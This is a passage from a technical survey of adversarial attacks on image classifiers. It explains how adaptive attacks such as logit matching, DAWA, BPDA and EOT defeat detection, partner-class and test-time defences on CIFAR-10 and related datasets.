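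These invented logits show how different attacks fail. They are listed in the order cat, dog, lorry, and the base label is "dog" in every row. The first picture is of a dog, and the others are attacked pictures of cats. With the mean, standard deviation and threshold used above, the defence flags a picture when the cat-against-dog shift is 3 or more.

| Picture | Logits | Average logits under noise | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Shift | Flagged? |
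|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine dog | (3, 7, 1) | (3.5, 6.5, 1) | −3 | 4 | 1 | No |
| PGD | (4, 14, 1) | (6, 11, 1.5) | −5 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Smallest change | (4.9, 5, 1) | (7, 3.5, 1) | 3.5 | 0.1 | 3.6 | Yes |
| PGD averaged over noise | (3, 16, 1) | (4, 12, 1) | −8 | 13 | 5 | Yes |
| Copied dog logits | (3, 7, 1) | (4, 6.5, 1) | −2.5 | 4 | 1.5 | No |

PGD fails because it keeps widening the lead of the wrong class, which raises $s_2$. A smallest-change attack such as C&W keeps $s_2$ small but leaves the picture so close to the boundary that noise easily reverses the label, which makes $s_1$ large. Averaging PGD over noise lowers $s_1$ by making the wrong label more stable, but it still rewards a larger lead, so $s_2$ stays abnormally high. In the invented example, the two effects cancel exactly.

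Although the attacker knew the defence, the averaged loss was still a base-model loss and contained nothing about the second stage.

Roth and colleagues had borrowed the averaging from Carlini and Wagner, who used it in 2017 against a detector based on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Their attack fooled that detector on 98 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures. Tramèr and colleagues say researchers often make this mistake, reusing an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

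The defenders also tried a more direct attack, backpropagating through their statistical test. They report that averaging worked better, but they don't give the loss function or the results for the direct attack. It may have failed because of a poor loss function or poor optimisation, and the paper doesn't include enough detail to tell which.

### Copying the logits of a genuine picture

A successful attack on this defence has to produce a wrong label with ordinary confidence and ordinary stability under noise. Tramèr and colleagues found a simple way to do this, which they call logit matching. For a picture of class $y$, the attacker chooses another class $t$ and a genuine picture $x_t$ of that class, and then uses PGD to minimise

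$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

If the match were perfect, the base classifier would return $t$ and $s_2$ would be the same as for the genuine picture. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss penalises overshooting. If the dog logit of $x_t$ is 7, a dog logit of 14 is as bad as one of 0.

The attack was run on the defenders' released code, with the wide ResNet and the 8/255 budget for which the original paper reports 71.4 per cent detection. It fooled the base classifier every time. The defence flagged 17 per cent of the attacked images with one noise source and 10 per cent with ten, even though the ten-source version needs thousands of noisy copies to classify one image.

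This first attack controlled $s_1$ only indirectly, because a picture can have the same logits as a genuine one and its logits can still change differently when noise is added. Tramèr and colleagues therefore averaged the matching objective over noise. The attack still fooled the classifier every time, and the defence now flagged none of the pictures, though it flags some clean ones.

The defenders and the attackers both averaged over noise, so the gap between 71.4 per cent and zero must come mainly from which loss they averaged. The defenders used a loss that grows with confidence, while Tramèr and colleagues used one that is lowest at a normal level of confidence. The attackers expect logit matching to work less well when the base classifier is adversarially trained, because its logits are harder to copy, but they leave this question open.

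### Logit mimicry and the retrained detectors

*Are Odds Really Odd?*, by Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, describes a very similar attack that its authors developed independently. Instead of copying one genuine picture, their logit mimicry attack copies a profile of the target class, made by averaging the logits of many pictures. The attacker minimises a weighted sum:

$$0.25\, M_{\text{clean}}(x') + 0.75\, M_{\text{noisy}}(x')$$

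$M_{\text{clean}}$ measures the mismatch between the attacked picture's logits and the class profile, and $M_{\text{noisy}}$ measures the same mismatch after noise is added. The first term limits $s_2$ directly, while the second addresses stability under noise. Both terms push the picture towards the same class, so they should conflict much less than the losses for fooling a classifier and evading a detector often do.

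They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-56 classifier, using 50 steps of targeted PGD at 8/255. They also built a second detector, which used a trained classifier instead of fixed thresholds and caught more of the ordinary attacks. With the false alarm rate set at 5 per cent, the original statistical test flagged at most 2.2 per cent of the mimicry examples and the trained detector at most 1.6 per cent. Both detectors flagged a smaller share of attacked pictures than of clean ones, probably because genuine pictures vary widely around the class average, while the attack moves pictures towards the average itself.

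A defender could respond by learning to detect suspiciously typical pictures. Hosseini and colleagues tested this by training a detector on the logits of mimicry examples, and it caught 62.7 per cent of them. When they changed the attack to target the new detector, the detection rate fell to 1.7 per cent.

They then retrained the detector repeatedly against the updated attacks. This raised detection of the original mimicry examples from 62.7 to 83.1 per cent, but the final detector caught only 2.9 per cent of examples from an attack adapted to it. A defender who tested only with the original attack would have seen the improvement and missed that the detector was still nearly useless against an informed attacker. These experiments did not retrain the base classifier. A later section considers the more general question of whether any second stage can succeed when an attacker can copy the logits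 of another class.

### When evading the detector also defeats the corrector

Both teams of attackers report how often the defence flagged their pictures, but not how accurate the corrected labels were. However, when this defence fails to flag a picture whose base label is wrong, the final label is always wrong too.

The correction rule keeps the base label $j$ when the defence does not flag a picture. In that case, $\bar r_{j,k}(x') - \tau_{j,k}$ is negative for every class $k$ other than $j$, and the score for $j$ is zero, so $G(x') = j$. If $j$ is wrong, the final label is wrong too.

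The logistic classifier $C_j$ does not use the thresholds to choose a label, but Roth and colleagues state in their appendix that the defence consults it only after detecting a picture as adversarial. They argue that $C_j$ would be hard to attack because it is shallow and has few inputs, which depend on random noise. Any such robustness does not help against an attacker who escapes detection, because the defence then never consults $C_j$.

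The detection rates therefore put an upper limit on the final accuracy. In the strongest attack by Tramèr and colleagues, every base label was wrong and the defence flagged nothing, so the corrected accuracy on those pictures was zero with either correction method. In their first attack with one noise source, the defence flagged 17 per cent of the pictures, so the corrected accuracy was at most 17 per cent, and lower if the corrector mislabelled any of those. For logit mimicry against the original test, the final label can be right for at most 2.2 per cent of the pictures, plus any whose base label the attack failed to change.

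The reasoning doesn't work in reverse, because the corrector may still mislabel a picture that the detector flags, as the errors under the original defence-aware attack show. It also depends on the corrector running only on flagged pictures. A defence that corrected every picture could still recover the true label of one its detector had missed, so an evaluator would have to measure the final labels directly.

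As with Wang and colleagues' detector, an attacker could also try to trigger a false alarm on a picture that the base classifier labels correctly. With the looser thresholds, the defence flagged 4.5 per cent of clean pictures and clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points, which suggests that nearly every false alarm produced a wrong label. Neither team needed to do this, because evading detection already worked on nearly every picture.

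### The later black-box test

Logit matching requires the base classifier's gradients, which an attacker may not have. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood et al., 2020) tested nine defences, including this one, against attackers who could not see the network's weights. The strongest of these attackers has the training pictures and can submit pictures to the defence. The attacker labels the training pictures with the defence's answers, trains a substitute network on them, attacks the substitute with standard methods and submits the resulting adversarial pictures to the defence.

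On CIFAR-10, the undefended classifier correctly labelled 25.9 per cent of the pictures when the attacker had all the training data and used an untargeted MIM attack. The defence raised the defender's success rate by 31.9 points, to 57.8 per cent. The gain averaged 19.3 points across five attackers who had between 1 and 100 per cent of the training data. Only one other of the nine defences gained more than 25 points against any attack on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the average gain was only 2.32 points.

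Mahmood and colleagues treated the defence as a detector. They counted every flagged picture as a failed attack and ignored its corrected label, so the 57.8 per cent includes pictures that the corrector might have mislabelled.

Their version also raised far more false alarms than the original. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 21 points from 92.78 per cent, whereas Roth and colleagues had lost between 0.2 and 4.5 points with the wide ResNet. If false alarms caused the whole drop, the defence flagged roughly 23 per cent of the clean pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. Flagging 23 per cent of the attacked pictures at random would have added about 17 points to the undefended score, more than half of the measured gain.

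The comparison is worse for the defence on Fashion-MNIST. With all the training data and the same attack, the defence flagged or correctly labelled at most 13.5 per cent of attacked pictures, while clean accuracy had fallen by 18 points. If false alarms caused all of that fall, the detector flagged clean pictures more often than attacked ones.

Part of the problem may be the re-implementation, which used a different network, a single noise source and much weaker PGD examples to set the thresholds. The reported settings are also hard to interpret, because the nominal false-alarm rates cannot be the true ones. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 0.3 per cent at a nominal rate of 1 per cent and 99.3 per cent at a nominal rate of 80 per cent, whereas a higher true rate would lower clean accuracy.

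The 2021 journal version of *Beware the Black-Box* gives budgets of 0.05 (about 13/255) for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST, so the CIFAR-10 results are not directly comparable with the white-box results at 8/255. It also compares this attacker with one who trains the substitute on the original labels and never queries the defence. On Fashion-MNIST, querying the defence raised the attack's success rate against the noise-based detector by 20 per cent or more. The attacker achieved this despite discarding every training picture that the defence flagged, since the substitute network had no "adversarial" class.

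## What happens when extra classes are mapped back to real ones?

Some defenders give every real class a partner class and train the network to put attacked pictures in the partner. They then recover the true label by reading "partner of cat" as "cat". This second stage is a simple, deterministic lookup, so an attacker can easily include it in the attack. Several published tests left the lookup out, and the measured robustness of one leading defence fell by half when an attack included it.

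### A partner for every class

*Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (Lindqvist, 2020) gives each real class a partner class to misdirect attacks. The network has $2K$ outputs for $K$ classes and trains on every picture twice, once with the real label and once with the partner's. A picture of a cat therefore gets a high probability for both "cat" and its partner, and an attack that looks for the nearest label other than "cat" tends to find the partner. The final label is the real class whose pair has the highest total probability. Under the C&W attack on CIFAR-10, this defence reached 86.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.3 per cent for an undefended classifier on clean pictures.

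Two other results suggest that the attack was searching in the wrong direction. Accuracy rose from 85.6 to 86.2 per cent when the attack ran for 100,000 iterations instead of 1,000. Accuracy fell to 69.9 per cent on pictures made against an undefended classifier, so an attacker who had never seen the defended network did better than one with full access to it. Lindqvist lists targeted attacks among those that could defeat the defence, but places them outside the threat model.

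Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, combined partner classes with adversarial training in a defence called DUCAT. They had compared four adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and found that, for more than 80 per cent of test pictures, a ten-step PGD attack fooled either all four or none. They concluded that some attacked pictures are too hard to force into their true class, and that trying to do so lowers accuracy on clean pictures.

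DUCAT gives these pictures somewhere else to go. Class $y$ has the partner $y + K$. In training, the label for a clean picture puts a weight of 0.75 on the true class and 0.25 on its partner, while the label for an attacked picture puts all its weight on the partner. For a clean picture $x$ and its attacked version $x'$, the basic version minimises

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.75 \log p_y(x) + 0.25 \log p_{y+K}(x)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2} \log p_{y+K}(x')$$

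When the network is in use, the second stage finds the class $j$ with the highest logit and returns $j$ if it is a real class and $j - K$ if it is a partner.

The weight of 0.25 and the timing both mattered. When Wang and colleagues instead put the whole label for clean pictures on the true class, the network did very well against ten-step PGD, the attack it had trained on, but collapsed under AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10, they switch DUCAT on at epoch 105 of 130. Starting at epoch 100 opened a gap of up to 20 points between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack. A network with partner classes can evidently learn to recognise one attack instead of becoming robust.

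### The reported gains and the attacker's knowledge

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adding DUCAT to standard adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 82.92 to 88.81 per cent and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74 to 58.61 per cent. The best of the 18 published methods Wang and colleagues chose for comparison scored 53.65 per cent under AutoAttack. The gains were smaller with some other training methods. With TRADES, which trains on pictures chosen to shift the classifier's probabilities as far as possible, robust accuracy rose by about half a point and clean accuracy fell by two.

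The attacker in these tests knows the network's architecture, weights, gradients and training data, but not the rule that maps extra classes back to real ones. Wang and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable because the rule is not part of the network's computation, and because a defender can shuffle the outputs so that the extra class paired with class $k$ is not always number $k + K$. They concede that an attacker could infer the pairing from repeated queries.

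An attacker with access to the weights should find it easier to work out which extra class is paired with each real one. DUCAT trains the network to give the partner a probability of about 0.25 on clean pictures, so the attacker could run a few dozen clean pictures of cats through it and see which output usually has the second-highest probability. Because the pairing would be so easy to recover, keeping it secret does not meet Kerckhoffs' standard.

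Wang and colleagues ran one test aimed at the partner classes, in which PGD pushed each picture towards a randomly chosen class for ten steps. DUCAT with standard adversarial training kept 70.23 per cent accuracy when the targets were real classes and 70.77 per cent when they were partners. Both figures are higher than the 65.10 per cent under untargeted PGD, and they conclude that targeted attacks are the lesser danger. But a single random target is a weak attack on any classifier, because most wrong classes are hard to reach from a given picture. A more informative comparison is with standard adversarial training without DUCAT, which scored 73.02 per cent on the same test. DUCAT's 13-point lead under untargeted PGD became a deficit of almost 3 points when the attack was aimed at real classes and no longer ended up in the partner class.

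The results at large budgets are also suspect. At 32/255, standard adversarial training kept 0.39 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, and adding DUCAT raised this to 6.74 per cent. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the defence generalises to unseen attacks. But the same pattern would appear if the attack were pushing images into the partner class, since a larger budget would only push them further in.

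### When is the final label wrong?

The second stage returns the true class $y$ in exactly two cases: when the top output is $y$ and when it is $y + K$. The attacker therefore succeeds only if one of the other $2K - 2$ outputs beats both:

$$\max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i > \max(z_y,\, z_{y+K})$$

The winner may itself be a partner, because the second stage turns "partner of dog" into "dog".

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and lorry, and an attacked picture of a cat produces these logits:

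| | Cat | Dog | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real class | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Partner | 3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Larger of the two | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The ordinary margin loss is 3 − 2 = +1, which counts as a successful attack, but the user still sees "cat" because cat's partner has the highest score. The bottom row gives the merged scores, $s_k = \max(z_k, z_{k+K})$. The margin between them is 1 − 3 = −2, which correctly counts as a failed attack. This margin is the task loss from the earlier section on what to optimise.

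Cross-entropy on the true class fails in the same way. The six probabilities are about 0.22 for cat, 0.60 for cat's partner and 0.17 for the four wrong outputs together. The gradient on each output other than cat equals that output's probability, so more than three-quarters of the upward push goes to cat's partner, the only one of these outputs that cannot help the attacker.

### The DAWA loss, term by term

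Yu and colleagues built DAWA to attack the true class and its partner together. Let $M$ be the highest logit among the other $2K - 2$ outputs. The attacker wants $\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) - M$ to be negative, and this quantity equals

$$\alpha\,(z_y - M) + (1 - \alpha)\,(z_{y+K} - M)$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 if the true class has a higher logit than its partner and 0 otherwise. DAWA makes three changes to this expression.

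The first is to rescale the logits. DAWA divides all of them by the gap between the highest and the second-highest:

$$\tilde z = \frac{z}{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}$$

The gap between the top two logits is then always 1, and the attack treats the divisor as a constant when it computes gradients. Rescaling counters the tiny cross-entropy gradients of a confident network. At the earlier logits of (16, 3, 1), it changes the true class's gradient from about −0.0000026 to about −0.03. The technique comes from an earlier attack loss called MIFPE.

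DAWA then replaces each margin with a cross-entropy on the rescaled logits, one for the true class and one for its partner.

Finally, it turns the switch $\alpha$ into a smooth weight:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

The constant $c$ sets how sharply the weight moves from one class to the other. With $c = 0$ both always get half, and with $c = 100$ the weight is almost a hard switch. In the example, the true class has a logit of 2 and its partner 3. With $c = 2$, the weight on the true class is $1/(1 + e^2)$, or 0.12, and its partner gets 0.88. The attack also treats $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes gradients. The full loss, which the attacker maximises, is

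$$L_{\text{DAWA}} = \alpha\, \mathrm{CE}(\tilde z, y) + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}(\tilde z, y + K)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy. The gap between the top two logits in the example is already 1, so rescaling changes nothing. The two cross-entropies are 1.50 and 0.50, and the loss is 0.12 × 1.50 + 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.62.

The rest of DAWA is PGD with momentum and a step size that shrinks over 100 steps. After each step it checks the final label after merging, and it stops as soon as that label is wrong. A 1,000-step version adds targeted runs, which push the picture towards a chosen wrong class and that class's partner.

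### What DAWA found

Yu and colleagues attacked DUCAT combined with each of three training methods: standard adversarial training, MART and Consistency-AT. MART gives special treatment to pictures that the network misclassifies, and Consistency-AT trains the network to respond alike to attacks on two altered copies of a picture. The table gives accuracy in per cent at 8/255. The column for models without DUCAT comes from Wang and colleagues.

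| Dataset and training method | Clean, with DUCAT | AutoAttack, without DUCAT | AutoAttack, with DUCAT | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 88.81 | 46.74 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.65 | 46.70 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 89.51 | 47.72 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 70.71 | 25.02 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 |
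| CIFAR-100, MART | 56.73 | 25.00 | 27.44 | 20.92 | 17.33 |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 72.29 | 25.39 | 25.66 | 19.16 | 14.21 |

DUCAT looks worst when compared with the same training method without it. Under AutoAttack, DUCAT appears to improve robustness in all six rows, but under DAWA it lowers robustness in all six, by between 7 and 17 points. AutoAttack is a fair test of the models without DUCAT because they have no second stage that it could miss. The gain in clean accuracy is real, but it comes with a loss of robustness.

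The CIFAR-100 figures may still be too high. If each targeted run takes 100 steps, as the untargeted attack does, a budget of 1,000 steps covers all nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10 but only about a tenth of the 99 in CIFAR-100.

The DAWA paper's opening chart and the first row of its table cover the same defence but report different numbers. The chart gives 56.80 per cent for AutoAttack, 35.60 for 100-step DAWA and 26.42 for 1,000-step DAWA. Some of these are higher than the table's figures and some are lower, and the paper doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that Yu and colleagues took some of the table from the DUCAT paper. The clean, AutoAttack and 100-step PGD results match the published ones to the second decimal place in all six rows. The published results were averages over three runs, which a fresh test would be unlikely to reproduce exactly. The table may therefore compare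 AutoAttack on an average of three networks with DAWA on a single one. Even so, 100-step DAWA beats AutoAttack by 21 points in the chart and 27 in the table, so the mismatch does not undermine the main result.

### Was AutoAttack told about the partners?

Neither paper explains how AutoAttack's successes were counted. The 58.61 per cent can't be AutoAttack's own tally on the $2K$ raw outputs, because that would count every cat classified as cat's partner as a success for the attacker, and DUCAT sends attacked pictures there on purpose. Most likely, Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the raw outputs and then applied the mapping rule to the finished pictures. Yu and colleagues describe the failure the same way.

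This procedure weakens AutoAttack in two ways. AutoAttack's losses favour the partner class, as the example shows. AutoAttack also stops attacking a picture once the picture counts as misclassified, so the later attacks in the suite are never run on a picture already classified as its partner class.

An evaluator could run a much simpler adaptive test by wrapping the network, in a few lines of code, so that it returns the $K$ merged scores $s_k$ instead of the $2K$ logits, and then running AutoAttack unchanged. Neither paper reports the result of this test, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 58.61 and 29.52 per cent is due to DAWA's special loss and how much is due to DAWA taking account of the mapping rule, which AutoAttack did not do.

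Evidence from a similar defence suggests how much the second cause can matter. Levi and Kontorovich (2024), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, also paired each class with an adversarial class and took the larger score in each pair. They ran AutoAttack with and without this merging step on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

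| Dataset | AutoAttack on raw outputs | AutoAttack on merged scores | Standard adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.31 | 40.08 | 51.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.16 | 18.17 | 24.12 |
| SVHN | 56.60 | 40.49 | 45.25 |

On SVHN, the defence scores 11 points above standard adversarial training in the raw test but 5 points below it in the merged test. Levi and Kontorovich used the merged figures for their main results and did not claim record robustness. They aimed to keep clean accuracy high, and reached 95.01 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 85.10 for standard adversarial training. When they gave the adversarial classes eight times as much weight in training, clean accuracy was 92.56 per cent and robust accuracy was 45.91. Partner classes seem to offer a different balance between clean and robust accuracy, which some users may want.

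Levi and Kontorovich call the attacker who knows the merging rule the least realistic one, since a defender could switch at any time between the maximum, the sum and the mean of each pair. Switching would add very little protection, because the sum and the mean always pick the same class, and a picture on which one wrong output has more than half of the total probability is misclassified under all three rules.

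Merging the scores is necessary but not enough. On CIFAR-10, the same defence kept 54.61 per cent accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, 14 points more than under AutoAttack on the merged scores. Attacking DUCAT with merged scores and a few steps of PGD might therefore still overstate its robustness.

### Does the smooth weight help?

Yu and colleagues tested values of $c$ from 0.1 to 100 on CIFAR-10. With standard adversarial training, the attack was strongest when $c$ was about 2 and gradually weakened as the weight approached a hard switch. They conclude that smoothing makes the attack stronger, which is probably right for their loss but does not imply that DAWA would beat a simple attack on the merged scores.

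The gradients in the cat example show why. A positive entry means that the attack tries to raise the logit.

| Loss | Cat | Cat's partner | The four wrong outputs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on "cat" | −0.78 | +0.60 | +0.17 |
| DAWA, $c = 100$ | +0.22 | −0.40 | +0.17 |
| DAWA, $c = 2$ | +0.10 | −0.28 | +0.17 |
| DAWA, $c = 1$ | −0.05 | −0.13 | +0.17 |
| Cross-entropy on merged scores | 0 | −0.16 | +0.16 |

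With the hard switch, DAWA lowers the logit of cat's partner and raises that of "cat" itself, which the next few steps may have to undo. A smaller $c$ reduces the effect, and at $c = 1$ both logits fall. Cross-entropy on the merged scores never has this problem, because it ignores the smaller member of each pair. The weakness of hard-switch DAWA is therefore little evidence of how the merged baseline would perform.

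The row for $c = 1$ is also a merged attack in disguise. If the evaluator adds the probabilities of each pair, the cross-entropy on the true class is $-\log(p_y + p_{y+K})$. Its gradient splits the downward push in proportion to $p_y$ and $p_{y+K}$, and the true class's share is

$$\frac{p_y}{p_y + p_{y+K}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

This is DAWA's smooth weight with $c = 1$. At that setting, DAWA has the same gradient as ordinary cross-entropy on summed pairs, apart from the rescaling. The best reported value of $c$ is about 2, which is close to 1. An evaluator could therefore have closely approximated DAWA by summing the pairs and running a standard attack, but a comparison of the two attacks on the same networks is missing.

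A stronger baseline could only lower DUCAT's robust accuracy further, because DAWA's adversarial examples would remain valid. Wang and colleagues do not appear to have replied, and no independent team seems to have repeated the test.

Jatho, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*, reached a similar conclusion about defences that add a single "none of the above" class, which rejects an attacked picture without recovering its label. They worked out how seven attacks on image classifiers and one on text classifiers fail against the extra class, then adapted each attack to overcome it. The adapted attacks showed that adding such a class is not enough to stop adversarial examples.

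## How do attacks cope with a second stage that is random, non-differentiable or runs its own optimisation?

PGD can attack the final label only if it gets a useful gradient through the second stage. A rounding step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. A random second stage gives a different gradient on every run, and one that runs its own optimisation may take dozens of steps that standard attack code skips. The RobustBench leaderboard excludes all three kinds of model to keep its standard tests accurate, so designers of such defences have to build their own attacks. When Croce and colleagues re-tested nine of these defences in 2022, all nine were less robust than originally reported.

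Most of the second stages in this section repair the picture and then classify it again. If $h(x)$ is the repaired picture, the final label is $f(h(x))$, and the attacker changes $x'$ to raise the loss at $h(x')$.

### Substituting a smooth function in the backward pass

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. It runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient as if the awkward part were a smooth function. One step of the attack goes as follows:

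1. Run the real repair to get $u = h(x')$, and compute the classifier's loss at $u$.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to $u$.
3. Pass this gradient back through a smooth stand-in for $h$. The usual stand-in is the identity function, which leaves the gradient unchanged.
4. Take a PGD step on $x'$ and run the real repair again.

With the identity as the stand-in, the approximation is

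$$\nabla_{x'} L(h(x'), y) \approx \nabla_u L(u, y)\,\big|_{u = h(x')}$$

Suppose the repair rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16. A value of 100 becomes 96, and a tiny change to the original value has no effect on the classifier. BPDA computes the gradient at 96 and applies it to the 100. If the gradient is positive, the attack raises the value to 105, which rounds to 112. The attacker has then used 5 units of the perturbation budget to change the classifier's input by 16.

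Each attack step requires one run of the repair plus the usual forward and backward pass through the classifier. Croce and colleagues used a version of BPDA against a defence that runs gradient descent on each new image to find corrections to the network's internal activations. Its designers had argued that the gradients were too hard to compute. The attackers let the optimisation finish, treated the corrections as constants and differentiated only the final classification. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, accuracy was 34.5 per cent under an oblivious PGD attack, 9.5 per cent under BPDA, and 5.6 per cent under BPDA combined with APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD.

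The identity function approximates the repair less well as the repair takes more steps. SOAP repairs a picture by making the classifier's outputs agree on two altered copies of it. It takes five gradient steps at each of eleven repair budgets and keeps the best result. Croce and colleagues pushed all the intermediate pictures towards a wrong label by averaging the gradients at those pictures, rather than using only the gradient at the final repaired picture. Accuracy fell from a reported 51.02 per cent to 3.7 per cent.

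In the original SOAP evaluation, single-step FGSM often beat multi-step PGD, which is a warning sign. An evaluator should also suspect BPDA's differentiable stand-in if BPDA does no better than an oblivious attack, or if steps along the stand-in's gradient often fail to raise the true loss.

### Averaging over the defence's randomness

If the second stage draws random numbers $r$ on each run, an attack tuned to one draw may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, targets the average loss instead. At every step the attacker runs the defence $N$ times on the same picture and averages the gradients:

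$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(x', y; r)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_{x'} L(x', y; r_i)$$

Averaging $N$ draws shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. Suppose one entry of the true gradient is 0.1 and a single draw adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. PGD uses only the sign, which it gets right 54 per cent of the time with one draw, 84 per cent with 100 draws and about 98 per cent with 400. However, each attack step then takes 100 or 400 times as long as with one draw.

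The attacker is using too few draws if the attack keeps getting stronger as $N$ rises, or if its success depends heavily on the random seed. Fixing the seed separates the effect of the randomness from the effect of the repair. Croce and colleagues fixed it for a defence that repairs a picture with a contrastive loss, which compares altered copies of the picture with copies of other pictures. The defence's accuracy was 58.4 per cent when the attacker averaged over 16 draws and 56.4 per cent with the seed fixed, so randomness accounted for only about two percentage points.

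Mixup Inference shows why the averaging has to happen inside the attack. The defence blends the input with randomly chosen images, but its designers tested it by averaging only finished perturbations. If one perturbation raises a colour value by 8 and another lowers it by 8, the average leaves the value unchanged, and the attack uses none of its perturbation budget there. EOT averages the gradients before each step, so every step updates the same image and can use the full step size. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which included the blending, cut accuracy from about 57 to 43.9 per cent.

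ME-Net deletes pixels at random and fills them in by matrix estimation, which infers missing entries from the pattern of the remaining ones. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients over the random deletions, which cut the accuracy of the version with standard training from 35 to 15 per cent.

### Differentiating through an inner optimisation

When a repair consists of smooth operations, the attacker can compute its exact gradient. Suppose the repair starts at $u_0 = x'$ and takes $T$ gradient steps to lower some auxiliary loss $A$:

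$$u_{t+1} = u_t - \eta\, \nabla A(u_t)$$

A small change to $u_t$ changes $u_{t+1}$ by the factor $J_t = I - \eta H_t$, where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $A$ at $u_t$. The chain rule multiplies these factors:

$$\nabla_{x'} L = J_0^{\top} J_1^{\top} \cdots J_{T-1}^{\top}\, \nabla_{u_T} L$$

Identity BPDA amounts to setting every $J_t$ to $I$. The full product also captures how changing the image alters the defence's repair. The software never builds the matrices, but it has to store every intermediate step or recompute it during the backward pass. Recomputing, known as gradient checkpointing, saves memory but takes longer.

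The product of the steps' derivatives can also vanish or explode. Over 40 steps, a change halved at each step shrinks to about one trillionth of its size, while a change multiplied by 1.5 at each step grows about 11 million times. The symptoms are gradients close to zero, overflow errors, and gradients that differ greatly between nearby pictures. A vanishing gradient may also be accurate, because small changes have no effect if the repair sends all nearby pictures to the same result. The attacker then needs a larger move, perhaps from a different starting point.

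Croce and colleagues found two defences for which exact gradients were easy to compute. ATLD+ takes a single gradient step to make the picture look clean to a second network. Its designers tested it on adversarial pictures made against other models and reported 65.07 per cent accuracy. An attack that computed the gradient through this step reduced accuracy to 12.6 per cent. Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP) adds noise to ten copies of the picture, denoises each in ten steps and averages the classifier's probabilities. Its designers reported 69.71 per cent accuracy against an attack that treated the denoising as the identity. But all the denoising steps were differentiable, and an attack with exact gradients, 200 random draws and only ten iterations reduced accuracy to 33.7 per cent.

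Many repairs, like PGD, move by the sign of a gradient, and exact differentiation misses how the attacker could change the direction of these steps. The sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the exact $J_t$ for such a step is $I$, and the "full" gradient is no better than identity BPDA. The attacker can recover the missing information by replacing the sign with a steep smooth function, such as $\tanh$, in the backward pass.

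### When to attack without the second stage's gradient

In a transfer attack, the attacker creates an adversarial image against the base classifier or a simplified defence, then submits it to the real one. This works well when the second stage hides the gradient but barely changes the labels. The anti-adversary defence is an extreme case, as it takes two gradient steps that make the base classifier more confident in whatever label it has given. This flattens the loss and defeats PGD, but the final label is almost always the base label.

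The defence's designers reported 79.2 per cent accuracy. Croce and colleagues used APGD to generate adversarial images against the base classifier, then tested them on the defended system. The classifier and the defended system both scored 63.7 per cent on these images.

Transfer also helps when the defence is too slow to attack directly. Hedge Defense re-attacks every input with 20 steps of PGD, using a loss summed over all the classes. This is meant to change false labels more easily than true ones. The attackers ran BPDA and EOT on a version with only five steps, then tested the resulting images on the full version. Its accuracy was 61.1 per cent on these images, compared with 65.9 per cent on images made against the base classifier alone.

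Search attacks need no gradient. Score-based search, such as Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, so it suits a deterministic second stage with useless gradients but scores that still vary. It works poorly when random noise in the scores hides small improvements, or when the scores are saturated, as they are in the anti-adversary defence. RayS avoids the saturation problem because it uses only the final label. Accuracy after 10,000 RayS queries was 66.6 per cent with or without the defence.

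### Nine defences that adapt at test time

The table gives the results of all nine re-tests on CIFAR-10. The budget was 8/255, except for the activation-correcting defence, where it was 2/255. Running time is relative to the base classifier's.

| Defence | Running time | Reported accuracy (%) | Re-tested (%) | Base classifier alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 2× | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Hedge Defense | 46× | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
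| Anti-adversary | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Contrastive repair | 407× | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Activation correction | 59× | 50 (34.5 when repeated) | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| SOAP | 518× | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| ATLD+ | 4× | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| ADP | 176× | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

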